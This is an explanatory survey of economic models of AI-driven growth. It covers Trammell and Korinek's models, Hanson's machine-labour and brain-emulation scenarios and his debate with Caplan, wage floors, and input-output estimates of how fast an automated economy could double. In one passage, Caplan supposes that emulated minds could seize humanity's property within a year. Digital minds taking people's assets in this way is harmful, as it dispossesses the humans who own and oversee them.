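With constant returns, copying doesn't need falling prices. The standard survey of this subject is by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek. In their simplest case, Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, suppose that machines can replace people in all work:

Y = AK + BL.

K is the number of machines, L is the number of people, and B is what one person produces. A is what one machine produces, which can be interpreted as the number of new machines it can build in a year. If society invests a share s of output, and machines greatly outnumber people, the number of machines grows at the rate s·A. Economists call this an AK model. The $50,000 worker is an example with A = 1 and s = 1/2.

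In an AK model the thousandth machine adds as much as the first, because no input to production is scarce. Output therefore grows exponentially even without new inventions. If A also rises, growth is super-exponential. If A doubled every two years, growth of 50 percent a year would become 100 percent after two years and 200 percent after four. Output would still never become infinite at a finite date, because the growth rate rises only exponentially.

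Growth can speed up even if machines are imperfect substitutes for people, as long as the elasticity of substitution σ stays above 1. In an earlier and longer version of the survey, Trammell and Korinek (2020) compare how fast society can accumulate machines with how fast technology makes human labour more productive. Growth today can be no faster than the slower of these two rates, but with σ above 1 it eventually reaches the faster one. Most current estimates of σ for labour and capital as a whole are no higher than 1. If the argument from copying is right, digital workers will raise it.

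A model with constant returns to machines and labour alone assumes that land, minerals and energy are never scarce. Trammell and Korinek add a fixed input, which they call land, that has a constant share of output. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by that share, so 1 percent progress and a land share of 5 percent give growth of 20 percent a year. In Hanson's model, the exponents on the inputs sum to 0.77 rather than 1, and the same progress, with constant computer prices, gives only 4.3 percent. How much copying digital labour raises growth therefore depends largely on how important the fixed inputs are.

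Limits from natural resources seem minor at present. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of output, with no clear upward trend, and that people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth as sunlight. But if machines can't easily replace land or energy, those inputs will take a growing share of income as machines multiply, and in the long run they will limit growth. Trammell and Korinek expect this limit to matter only after a long period of fast growth.

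A more immediate condition is that machine labour can help produce more machine labour. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a model by the economists Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray, in which firms make robot services from capital and labour. If making them always takes human labour, robots raise the economy's maximum output, but growth still stops once the economy reaches it. If robots can do enough of this work themselves, growth continues as in an AK model. A digital worker that could do every office job but couldn't help make chips or build power plants might not meet this condition.

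Ordinary growth could lead to full automation even if robots never become cheaper, though probably very slowly. Trammell and Korinek work out when investors would start to buy robots at a fixed price instead of ordinary equipment. If a third of income goes to the owners of equipment, investors would start once the equipment per human worker is worth half the price of a robot. If a robot costs $1 million, that is $500,000 per worker. The economy eventually reaches this point because ordinary growth raises both wages and equipment per worker.

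### Automating production or automating research

Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone leads to fast growth more reliably than automating research alone, although much of the discussion of fast AI progress is about machines that do research. Once machines can produce goods, including more machines, the number of workers no longer limits growth. That limit remains if machines can only do research, because people still have to make the goods, including the research machines.

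In standard models, where new ideas become harder to find, long-run growth depends on how fast the number of researchers increases. Under one widely used estimate of that difficulty, automating only research raises technology's long-run growth rate from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year if population grows by 1 percent a year. Technology could still advance much faster for a time before settling at that rate, as investors add artificial researchers. If ideas become harder to find only slowly, automating only research could even produce hyperbolic growth, so its possible effects range more widely than those of automating production.

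If machines do the work of both ordinary workers and researchers, even weak returns to research are enough for hyperbolic growth in most versions of the model. Better technology makes machines more productive, more productive machines build more machines, and the additional machines do more research. The machines don't need to think better than people, because the growth comes from adding more of them.

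### Technology that improves with experience

In his main model, Hanson takes technical progress as given. In a variant, he lets it come from experience, so that faster growth leads to faster progress. General technology improves as total past output grows, and computers get cheaper as people accumulate experience with them. He sets the strength of both effects to match present growth, so that each doubling of past output raises the level of technology by about 17 percent, and each doubling of accumulated computer use cuts the price of computers by about 46 percent.

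The steady growth rate in this variant is

g = α·n / (1 − κ − φ − γ/(1 − ψ)),

where φ, at 0.23, measures how strongly general technology responds to experience, and ψ, at 0.89, does the same for computer prices. With today's exponents the bottom of the fraction is about 0.09. Dividing γ by 1 − ψ magnifies it roughly ninefold, so if machines take over work worth just 0.01 of labour's 0.25, the bottom of the fraction falls to about zero.

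By Hanson's figures, output doubles every 13 months instead of every 16 years when labour is set at 0.241. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. In the main model, the change to 0.241 shortens the doubling time only from 16 years to 14.

This sensitivity is a reason to be careful with the variant. Both versions reproduce the same past growth, but their predictions for what happens when machines take over 4% of human work differ completely. The variant also assumes that experience caused the entire fall in computer prices, though research and investment in better factories surely contributed. Hanson set the variant aside and based his estimates on the main model.

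### Taking over one job at a time

In the models so far, machine workers become worth buying in every job at once. Hanson's next version ranks a continuous range of jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do all the jobs below a border in this ranking, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up.

The jobs are complements, so a computer that takes over one job makes the work in all the others more valuable. Early on, this gain outweighs the loss of jobs, so wages rise as computers slowly take over work, which fits the history of automation so far. Once few human jobs remain to benefit, the effect on growth is at least as large as in the simple model. Hanson shows that the result also holds when he separates hardware from software and raw labour from education.

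The middle of the transition could be quick. Suppose jobs are ranked by people's advantage over computers, and that advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one-quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by an average of 22 percent a year, Hanson finds that computers go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. His equations give about six years if output per person grows by only 2 percent a year, so an economic boom doesn't change the speed much. How widely people's advantage varies across jobs has a larger effect. If it differs a hundredfold between those two points in the ranking, the same change takes about 16 years with slow growth.

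Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not speeding up and that labour's share of income has fallen only modestly, for reasons that may have little to do with AI. They cite tests by the economist William Nordhaus, which one of them has updated to 2025. Hanson had mentioned a projection, from his work on past growth rates, that the world economy would begin to double every one or two years from around 2025. That has not happened. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for the rest of the decade. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In Hanson's model, little happens until machines do a large part of the work, so slow growth today neither contradicts the model nor supports it.

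### Wages and the owners of machines

In Hanson's model, machine workers drive wages down to the cost of owning a machine that does the same work. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, because a machine may cost less than that. In his main example, wages halve every two years, so a wage of $50,000 would fall to about $1,600 after ten years. Output per person would rise about 77-fold over the same period. An investment income of $50,000 a year that grew at the same rate would reach almost $3.9 million a year.

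People as a group could become much richer while their labour lost nearly all its value, as long as they kept their share of the capital. People who own only their ability to work would not have this protection. But if human-only jobs kept a constant share of output and everyone worked in them, wages would grow with output per person, by about 30 percent a year in Hanson's 27-month example.

These results don't depend on who keeps a machine worker's pay. A member of a mailing list asked why the model assumed slavery, and Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that it did not. An investor can own the machine and collect its wages, or lend a free machine worker its purchase price and collect the repayments. Either way, the investor must recover the price. Hanson left out political intervention because he thought the first step was to see what would happen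 without it.

Other models give less gloomy results for wages. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If a country doubles its workforce with people who have the same skills, wages fall at first, then return to their old level once investors have supplied the newcomers with tools. If the newcomers have different skills, trade between the two groups raises the total earnings of the original workers. The table shows what happens to long-run wages when technical progress improves only the machines.

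| | Machines are perfect substitutes for people | Machines are close but imperfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Investors can multiply every input except people | Wages stay constant | Wages rise fast |
| Land or another fixed input is also needed | Wages fall towards zero | Wages may rise or fall |

In the last case, a land share of 5 percent would let wages rise unless σ were above 20, which would make people and machines almost interchangeable. Hanson's falling wages therefore depend on assuming both that machines and people are interchangeable as workers and that investment cannot expand every input. Wages can also fall if cheaper robots draw investment away from the equipment that makes people productive, leaving human workers with fewer tools. Trammell and Korinek call technology with this effect labour-depleting.

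In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo derives a floor for wages from a different argument. He finds that when computation can do all work, a person's wage approaches the value of the computation needed to replace that person. Computation stays scarce, so it always has a price, and human labour keeps a positive value because it saves some computation. Yet labour's share of income goes to zero. If machines had 99 times the computing power needed to replace all workers, workers would receive at most 1 percent of output.

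Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than they were before the machines came. A group of workers could leave for a zone without advanced AI and produce what they used to produce. If the market paid them less than that, their leaving would raise total output, which contradicts the assumption that markets use labour efficiently. The proof assumes that workers need only their own skills to produce. Restrepo acknowledges that it fails if they also need some other scarce resource, because the zone would have to outbid the machine economy for it. Hanson's diminishing returns could represent such a resource. Even where the proof holds, it applies only to the sum of all wages, so some workers may still lose a great deal.

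How suddenly wages fall depends on what holds automation back. In Hanson's model, and in one of Restrepo's cases, the obstacle is expensive computation. Firms use machines for a job only once they cost no more than the wage, and pay declines gradually. In Restrepo's other case, computation is plentiful but no program can yet do the job. People with the missing skill may earn very high wages because other work cannot proceed without them. When a program can do the last of their tasks, their pay drops at once to the cost of the computation that replaces them.

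### Who would pay for the copies

All these growth rates require someone to save. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998), written shortly before Hanson built his model of machine labour, treats growth as a matter of supply and demand for capital. Technology determines which investments are possible and what they return, and human impatience sets how much people will invest.

With his standard assumption about attitudes to risk, people will save a share s of their income only if the return on the worst project that anyone undertakes is at least

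R = (p − n) / (i − s).

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3 percent a year. Population growth, n, was 1.4 percent at the time. The fraction i is the share of an investment's total return that goes to the investor, and the rest goes to others, such as firms that copy an invention. Hanson somewhat arbitrarily sets i at one half. Total growth is s times R.

| Share of income saved | Return on the worst project | Growth of total output |
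|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% a year | 3.4% a year |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

The top row is Hanson's estimate for 1995, with spending on education and other skills counted as saving. The other rows follow from his formula. At ordinary rates of saving, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and returns rise only a little. Near the limit, saving can hardly increase, and returns and growth can rise very steeply. Hanson calls these the slow and fast modes of growth.

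To bring about the fast mode, a new technology must improve nearly every kind of investment, not just create a few spectacular ones. Investors race to be first to any project that promises an unusual return, starting earlier and spending more until the extra profit is gone, so reaching the fast mode depends on the worst project that still finds an investor. Hanson doubted in June 1998 that any single invention could improve investments so broadly. But he thought the gradual accumulation of technology might bring the fast mode by about 2150 if saving continued its historical rise. In a published comment, Bostrom objected that this trend rested on three reliable data points, and that people may have saved more just because life had become less risky. Hanson agreed that the extrapolation was problematic.

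One bottleneck Hanson listed was the slow and costly training of professionals who understand both computers and the fields that use them. Copying a trained worker removes this bottleneck, and since nearly every project needs labour, machine workers are an unusually good candidate for the broad technology he was looking for. Hanson also listed land, energy and regulatory approval, which copying does not remove.

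If his two models are combined, human owners with the same impatience and attitude to risk would invest about 40 percent of output before machine workers arrive and about 75 percent to sustain growth of 45 percent a year, counting education as investment, as before. They would accept this because the interest rate would be above 40 percent a year. Their consumption could still grow as fast as output, but it would be a much smaller share of output than before.

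Saving could also fall. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which young people save half their wages and old people spend everything they own. If robots become twice as productive, wages fall by about 29 percent, and so does saving. Output rises for one period and then falls below its original level, because the next generation can afford fewer machines. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that demand could also be a problem, because firms will cut production and investment if most people have little money and the owners already have all they want.

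These outcomes depend on particular assumptions about who saves. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital save a larger share of their income than people who live mainly on wages, so shifting income from workers to owners would more likely speed up the purchase of machines than slow it. They also show that when machines keep becoming more productive, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent super-exponential growth unless people very quickly lose interest in further consumption as they get richer.

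## The economy of brain emulations in The Age of Em

Hanson's 2001 model treats machine workers as interchangeable units of labour that investors buy. *The Age of Em* describes whose brains the workers copy, how fast they think, what they earn and how long their careers last. Hanson assumes that computers can emulate human brains cheaply, then applies standard results from economics, physics and computer science to work out what would follow. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

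### From a few scans to a labour market

The first people scanned are at the peak of their careers, and the scans destroy their brains. Later scans are of younger people, who learn better. Engineers can copy an em or change its speed, but they don't understand the brain well enough to redesign it beyond limited tweaks.

Employers copy trained ems until pay falls close to the cost of running one more, as it did for the contract lawyers. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once ems of just 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks. Energy and cooling cost about as much as renting the hardware.

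Suppose the hardware for one em rents for $1,000 a year, and energy and cooling cost another $1,000. Most ems would then earn less than about $8,000. A human who needs $20,000 to live on couldn't compete, and in Hanson's scenario humans retire and live on their investments in the em economy. Wages make up a larger share of world income than today, but ems earn most of them and pay much of the money to the owners of the hardware and power plants. This doesn't contradict Restrepo's result that labour's share goes to zero, because he counts only human wages.

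All the copies of one person form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. With eight billion people alive, the originals of those clans would be one person in eight million. Hanson says ems would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists are today. "Spurs" do most of the work. These are copies that start when a workday begins and end or retire when it is over. A spur costs a half or a third as much as a longer-lived em, but what it learns from its task is lost.

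### Speed and subjective time

The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, from a millionth to a million times human speed. An em that runs a thousand times as fast as a person, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, therefore costs about a thousand times as much as one at human speed. The same budget buys about the same amount of thinking whether an owner runs many slow ems or fewer fast ones, which is one reason to accept Hanson's claim that fast minds would not in themselves raise economic growth by much. Language models, by contrast, gain little speed when fewer of them share a machine.

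Subjective time is time as the em experiences it. A kilo-em lives through 1,000 subjective years in a calendar year, or 83 in a month. Hanson expects roughly this speed to be typical because skills go out of date quickly. A person who works for 45 years today sees the world economy double about three times and has to keep learning. If the economy doubles every month, an em at 1,200 times human speed can fit a century-long career into one doubling, so its early training stays useful until the end. Slower ems see their jobs change during their careers.

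Ten doublings would then take ten months but contain ten subjective centuries, which Hanson considers enough time for a whole age of cultural change. No single em would work through the whole period, because minds become less flexible with experience and Hanson expects ems to retire within a few subjective centuries.

The physical world doesn't speed up with the ems. If a factory needs five weeks to build another factory, a kilo-em waits 96 subjective years for it. Signals take time to travel too, so kilo-ems have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. The economy may therefore change very little in a subjective century if the work is waiting for new hardware.

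### Growth by eras

Hanson gives two arguments that such an economy would double about every month. One extrapolates from history. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he divides the past two million years into three eras, each with steady exponential growth.

| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the era before | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
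| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times | 10 so far |

Each change of era took less time than one doubling of the old economy. If the next change follows this pattern, it will take less than 15 years, and growth will become 60 to 250 times faster. In a recorded talk, Hanson describes a transition of perhaps ten years or less, after which the economy doubles roughly every month for a year or two, until something else happens.

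Hanson offers an explanation for the change that fits the numbers, though it can't be inferred from them alone. Foragers could easily have more children, but they ran short of new sources of food. Farmers ran short of good land. Industrial economies have plenty of land and can build machines quickly, but they can't add skilled workers at the same pace, so extra machines bring diminishing returns. Ems would end the shortage of skilled workers. Hanson also suggests that a faster kind of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, which would explain why people didn't adopt it earlier.

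### What two jumps can show

The historical argument rests on two changes in the growth rate, and the data behind them are thin. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000), a working paper, used 54 estimates of world output. Nobody measured output for most of history, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from population estimates. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates.

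He fitted two kinds of curve to the series. One adds up four exponential curves and misses the data by an average of 1.8 percent. The other uses three, with each era blending into the next, and misses by 1.7 percent. Their forecasts differ widely, however. If the next speed-up resembles an earlier one, the four-part curve gives a new doubling time of about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years, while the blended curve gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The forecasts differ mostly because the four-part curve treats the early spread of industry as a separate era, with a doubling time of 58 years.

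Hanson preferred the blended curve, on which the industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years but hasn't yet reached full speed, because older, slower kinds of growth still hold it back. The 6.3-year figure would explain why Hanson's forecast in the IEEE Spectrum article is a new doubling time of between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives three weeks to three months instead.

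If industry were still speeding up as the blended curve implies, world output would have grown by a factor of about 2.7 between 2000 and 2019. It only doubled, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Hanson also tested both curves by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-part curve predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, while the blended curve predicted 22-fold. But this tests whether the curves can extend an era that has already begun, which is easier than forecasting a new one. A forecaster in 1700 would have known of only one jump, the 250-fold speed-up from foraging to farming. Dividing farming's 900-year doubling time by 250 gives an industrial doubling time of 3.6 years, about a quarter of the true figure.

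The date is even less certain. Hanson's sample dates for the next transition run from 1963 to 2162, depending on the curve and on which past era the present one resembles. His estimates of the new doubling time have also changed. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, June 1998) put it between one month and four years. In the abstract of his later version of the working paper, he writes that the historical pattern only "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

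Roodman shows that the same history can be modelled without separate eras. He estimates a model in which the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy, by about 46 percent for each doubling of output, with random shocks. On his graph, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are gentle waves around a straight line. Projected forward, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047. Roodman doesn't take that literally, and he points out that it conflicts with the steady growth of income per person in the United States since 1820. Hanson's eras fit that steady growth better, but in his four-part curve the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ancestors two million years ago, at a level too small to notice.

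The data may be too poor to show whether growth jumped or accelerated smoothly. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one participant who had built such a statistical model doubted that the mathematics offers more insight than verbal argument. Two jumps are a good reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent, but they can't support a forecast as precise as one month.

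### How fast factories could copy themselves

Hanson's other argument is that if factories can make workers as well as machines, output can double as fast as factories can reproduce themselves and everything they depend on. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, quotes the book's central passage in a critical review on Econlib. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took no longer, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concludes that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months, and he uses a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book.

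A doubling time of one month would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year, whereas output doubles in 18 months in the 2001 model, which has diminishing returns. The printer example is a weak basis for such a high rate. An em economy would also have to reproduce its chip factories, mines and power plants, and the slowest of these to reproduce could limit overall growth. Other estimates are longer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts the replication time of a machine shop or industrial park at months to a year, and *The industrial explosion* gives about a year for robot factories with current physical technology.

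A commenter on Caplan's review asked what the ems would produce. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. The doubling is therefore largely an increase in the number of ems and the equipment that runs them.

### Human minds in a fast economy

Like Hanson's earlier uploads, ems would have only human minds. They would be copies of the most productive people, with a few tweaks, but they would work longer hours and many would think far faster. In Bostrom's terms, the em economy might be a collective superintelligence and its fastest members might be speed superintelligences, but it would contain no quality superintelligence unless someone built one.

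New ideas also contribute less to growth in this economy than in ours, because so much of the growth comes from adding workers and equipment. Hanson still expects innovation to matter greatly. He thinks most of it comes from people who build and use things, and only a small part from research laboratories, as he also argued in his debate with Yudkowsky. A product can have thousands of parts, so even a very large improvement to one of them improves the whole only a little. On this view, progress consists of many small gains spread across many firms, and no firm gets far ahead of the others through a single invention.

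But ems could work on AI that doesn't copy a brain, and such AI might surpass them. Around the time of the book, Hanson estimated that at past rates this kind of AI would take two to four centuries to reach human level in a typical subfield. The world economy doubles about 20 times in three centuries. If ems arrived when AI researchers were halfway to human level, ten doublings would remain, which would take ten months at one doubling a month. AI would progress far faster than before in calendar time, but no faster relative to everything else. If half of the em economy's growth came from simply making more ems, the same progress would take 20 doublings.

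Those who expect a much shorter em era make a different calculation. Suppose a firm puts a million ems to work on AI, each 100 times as good as an average researcher and a million times as fast. If only a thousand average researchers work on AI today, progress would be 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

Hanson replies mainly that a million ems at that speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. He adds that ems could speed up most other kinds of research in the same way, that people differ less in research ability than their publication records suggest, and that in some fields where economists have measured progress, it rises only with about the square root of the number of researchers. He grants that ems could help AI researchers by letting them examine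 and alter a working brain, but he compares this to reading another programmer's tangled code and doubts that it would even double the speed of progress.

The square root alone would still leave the em era short. It would reduce the speed-up from 100 billion to about 316,000, so three centuries of work would take about eight hours. The number of researchers the em economy can employ at the start matters more. The next table assumes that the remaining AI research would take a thousand people 150 years, and that the number of em researchers doubles every month along with the economy.

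| Em researchers at the start | Progress rises in proportion to researchers | Progress rises with their square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 1,000,000 | 5 weeks | 9 months |

In three of these four cases, the em economy doubles about nine times or more before the other kind of AI catches up, which supports Hanson. But the result also depends on how fast the economy grows. If it doubled only once a year, a million researchers would finish in less than two months without diminishing returns, or in 2.8 years with square-root returns, and the economy would double fewer than three times before then. If Hanson is wrong about monthly doubling, his long age of human-level minds becomes much less likely.

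The order of events Hanson expected also looks doubtful. He thought AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, but AI agents that don't copy anyone's brain already do paid programming work, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Developers can also retrain these agents and change their design, which Hanson assumes is mostly impossible for ems. The book's conclusions about wages and the number of workers may still apply to AI agents, but its assumption that the workers' minds stay human does not.

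Hanson has since allowed for this possibility. In a later statement, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he named an economy dominated by AI as the most likely cause of the next jump in growth, perhaps in the form of ems or perhaps in "more alien forms". He added that an even faster kind of growth might follow within a year or two. He has not given up the em scenario. According to the organiser's summary of *What if cheap emulations* (Hanson, 2023), he suggested that the age of ems could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. In 2026 he gave another talk under the book's title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

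### Caplan's objections

Caplan called the forecast of monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth. Zoning rules alone might be enough, and natural resources or good locations could run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at human speed. Caplan also objected to Hanson's reasoning, arguing that a claim this extraordinary starts with a probability near zero and that two weak arguments can't raise it far. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

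Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument to rule out farming or industry. Obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He thought people would have a strong motive to overcome the obstacles to ems too, since the first city or nation to do so might quickly dominate the world.

In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month would have to overcome an accelerating series of bottlenecks, because bigger and faster changes meet more obstacles. He thought one chance in a million was a generous estimate for monthly doubling, even if ems existed. He predicted that at least 95 percent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him, and said that Hanson was applying growth theory to a situation it was never designed for. In a short summary on Econlib a few days after his review,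 he added that the economy will never double in a year, let alone in a month. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could remove within a year. This was a fair question, since Caplan's summary lists only broad kinds of bottleneck.

Hanson's precedents show that growth can jump, but they don't settle the matter either, because people had a few centuries to clear the obstacles to industry and a few millennia to clear those to farming. Ems would have perhaps ten years, which is very little time if laws and politics keep moving at human speed. A commenter on Econlib suggested that ems would conduct their own politics a thousand times faster, but this would help only if people let them decide.

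The two economists also disagreed about what ems would be like. Caplan expected investors to copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and to treat the copies as slaves. He argued that when workers can't quit, fear can motivate even difficult work, as it did for Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to work only for routine physical labour, and that the best guide to ems is what motivates the few hundred most productive people alive. He noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked about 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, yet comparisons with people today still help to explain those men.

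Caplan thought that if he was right about this, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. According to Hanson's *Caplan Debate Status*, Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong, though Hanson counted only 63 percent from the particulars. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson argued that low wages and fast growth don't depend on how robot-like ems are. This seems right, because both follow from the low cost of copying a capable worker. How robot-like ems are might still affect the pace of invention, if frightened workers are less creative.

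Caplan also used subjective time to argue against Hanson's hope that humans would live comfortably on their investments. About 100 generations of ems might pass in one calendar year. If each had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance of it happening within the year would be about 40 percent. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the age of ems, which might last a year or two.

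## How fast machines could build more machines

A digital worker needs a chip to run on, and the chip needs a building, cooling and electricity. For physical jobs, the worker also needs a robot or other machine to control. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible loop in which robots mine the raw materials and build and run chip factories, and the new chips are used to train better AI systems, which design better robots. Each turn of this loop would take much longer than copying a program, which takes minutes, because it includes building a factory. Since the 1940s, economists have had a method for calculating how fast such a loop could run.

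### An economy with two industries

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the dollars of electricity that go into each dollar of aluminium. The mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how to calculate the fastest an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it produces. Economists can combine his method with Leontief's tables to estimate how fast a real economy could grow without needing more people.

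Suppose an economy has only two industries, machinery and electricity. Robots and computers, which count as machinery, do all the work. A factory containing $1 of machinery uses $0.20 of electricity a year to make $1 of machinery. A power plant containing $5 of machinery makes $1 of electricity a year. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything.

To make $100 of machinery a year, this economy needs $100 of machinery in its factories. They use $20 of electricity, so it needs another $100 of machinery in power plants. It can therefore add $100 a year to a stock of $200. If it divides the new machinery equally, both industries grow at 50 percent a year and double every 1.4 years. In symbols,

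g = 1 / (m + e·p),

where g is the growth rate, m is the machinery in a factory per dollar of yearly output, e is the electricity that the factory uses per dollar of output, and p is the machinery in a power plant per dollar of yearly output.

If power plants needed twice as much machinery, growth would fall to 33 percent a year, and doubling would take 2.1 years. Even if factories needed no machinery, the power plants would still limit growth to 100 percent a year. Every essential industry sets a limit like this, and the whole economy grows more slowly than the lowest one.

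With hundreds of industries, the same bookkeeping takes the form

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the output of every industry. Table A gives the goods that each industry uses up, D the equipment it must replace, and B the equipment it needs for each dollar of yearly output. The equation divides the economy's output among supplies, replacement equipment and expansion. Solving it gives the fastest growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

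### A fully automated American economy

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, solved this equation for the United States in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He started with 398 industries and the production methods of 2017, the year of the latest detailed tables. He then added two industries, robots and computing, to replace all human labour, and assumed no other new technology.

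A $30,000 robot working around the clock at a job that pays people $30 an hour earns back its price in about six weeks. The economy takes much longer to double because robots are only a small part of what it has to reproduce. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robots make up 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Machinery rises from 1.1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction from under 5 percent to almost 20 percent.

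The table shows how long the economy takes to double as Binder adds one cost after another. "Emergency use" means plants run day and night, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance.

| Costs included | Plants used as today | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
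| Delivery and construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder's headline figure of about a year therefore leaves out consumption. To include it, he uses a standard formula for how much a society would choose to save:

actual growth = (maximum growth − ρ) / η,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as they get richer. Setting ρ to 10 percent a year and η to 1.5 reproduces the bottom row. Under emergency use, society then reinvests a little over half of its output after replacing worn-out equipment.

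That is a lot by present standards. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter account of the argument, notes that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces old equipment. Binder expects people to save more once automated factories no longer need workers, because returns will be higher and rivals will be investing too. If two equal countries could each grow at 80 percent a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. If people reinvested only a fifth of the surplus, doubling would take about six years instead of 1.2.

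The results are less sensitive to the cost of replacing workers. Binder estimates that a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers, or about 16 per chip. Epoch AI's figure is similar, at 15 per chip. But Binder's estimate starts from the computation a human brain performs and assumes chips run at top speed, which they rarely do when generating text. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the economy still doubles in 2.1 years with plants used as they are today.

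Binder uses coarser tables for other rich countries and finds that, with free labour, the doubling time would be 1.8 years in Germany, 1.4 in Japan and 1.0 in France. So the American result doesn't seem to depend on anything unusual about American industry.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose the two-industry economy has $100 of machinery in power plants but only $20 in factories, so most of the power plants stand idle. If all new machinery goes into factories at first, they double every eight months and can use all the available electricity after 1.6 years. If the two industries grow together from then on, generating capacity has doubled three years after the start, and the next doubling takes only 1.4 years.

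In the second part of his series, Binder does a similar calculation for the real economy, with 71 industries. He keeps consumption and foreign trade at their present levels and lets a planner direct everything else towards growth. Machinery and metals double within months because the economy produces so little of them now. Energy grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and power plants need a lot of equipment.

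| Energy output | Plants used as today | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

Even in the best of these cases, energy output can't double in the first two years. If new equipment takes half a year to come into use and the economy saves half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years under emergency use and the second takes another 2.3. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't help, because the industries that make machines can't absorb the money any faster. Tearing down offices and shops for their materials would save a few months at most.

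Binder measures time from the point when machines can do all the work, and he assumes a planner who makes no mistakes. Real investors would need time to notice the opportunity and learn how to build automated factories. But an economy close to full automation might already have many of the machines it needs.

### Construction delays

A machine can't help to make other machines until it is installed, and in a fast-growing economy waiting is expensive. Suppose that new machinery in the two-industry economy comes into use T years after a factory makes it. The machinery entering use today dates from a time when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(−gT), so growth falls from 0.5 to

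g = 0.5·e^(−gT).

With a delay of one year, the growth rate g is 0.35, and the doubling time rises from 1.4 to 2.0 years. The increase is less than a year because waiting has a smaller effect when growth is slower.

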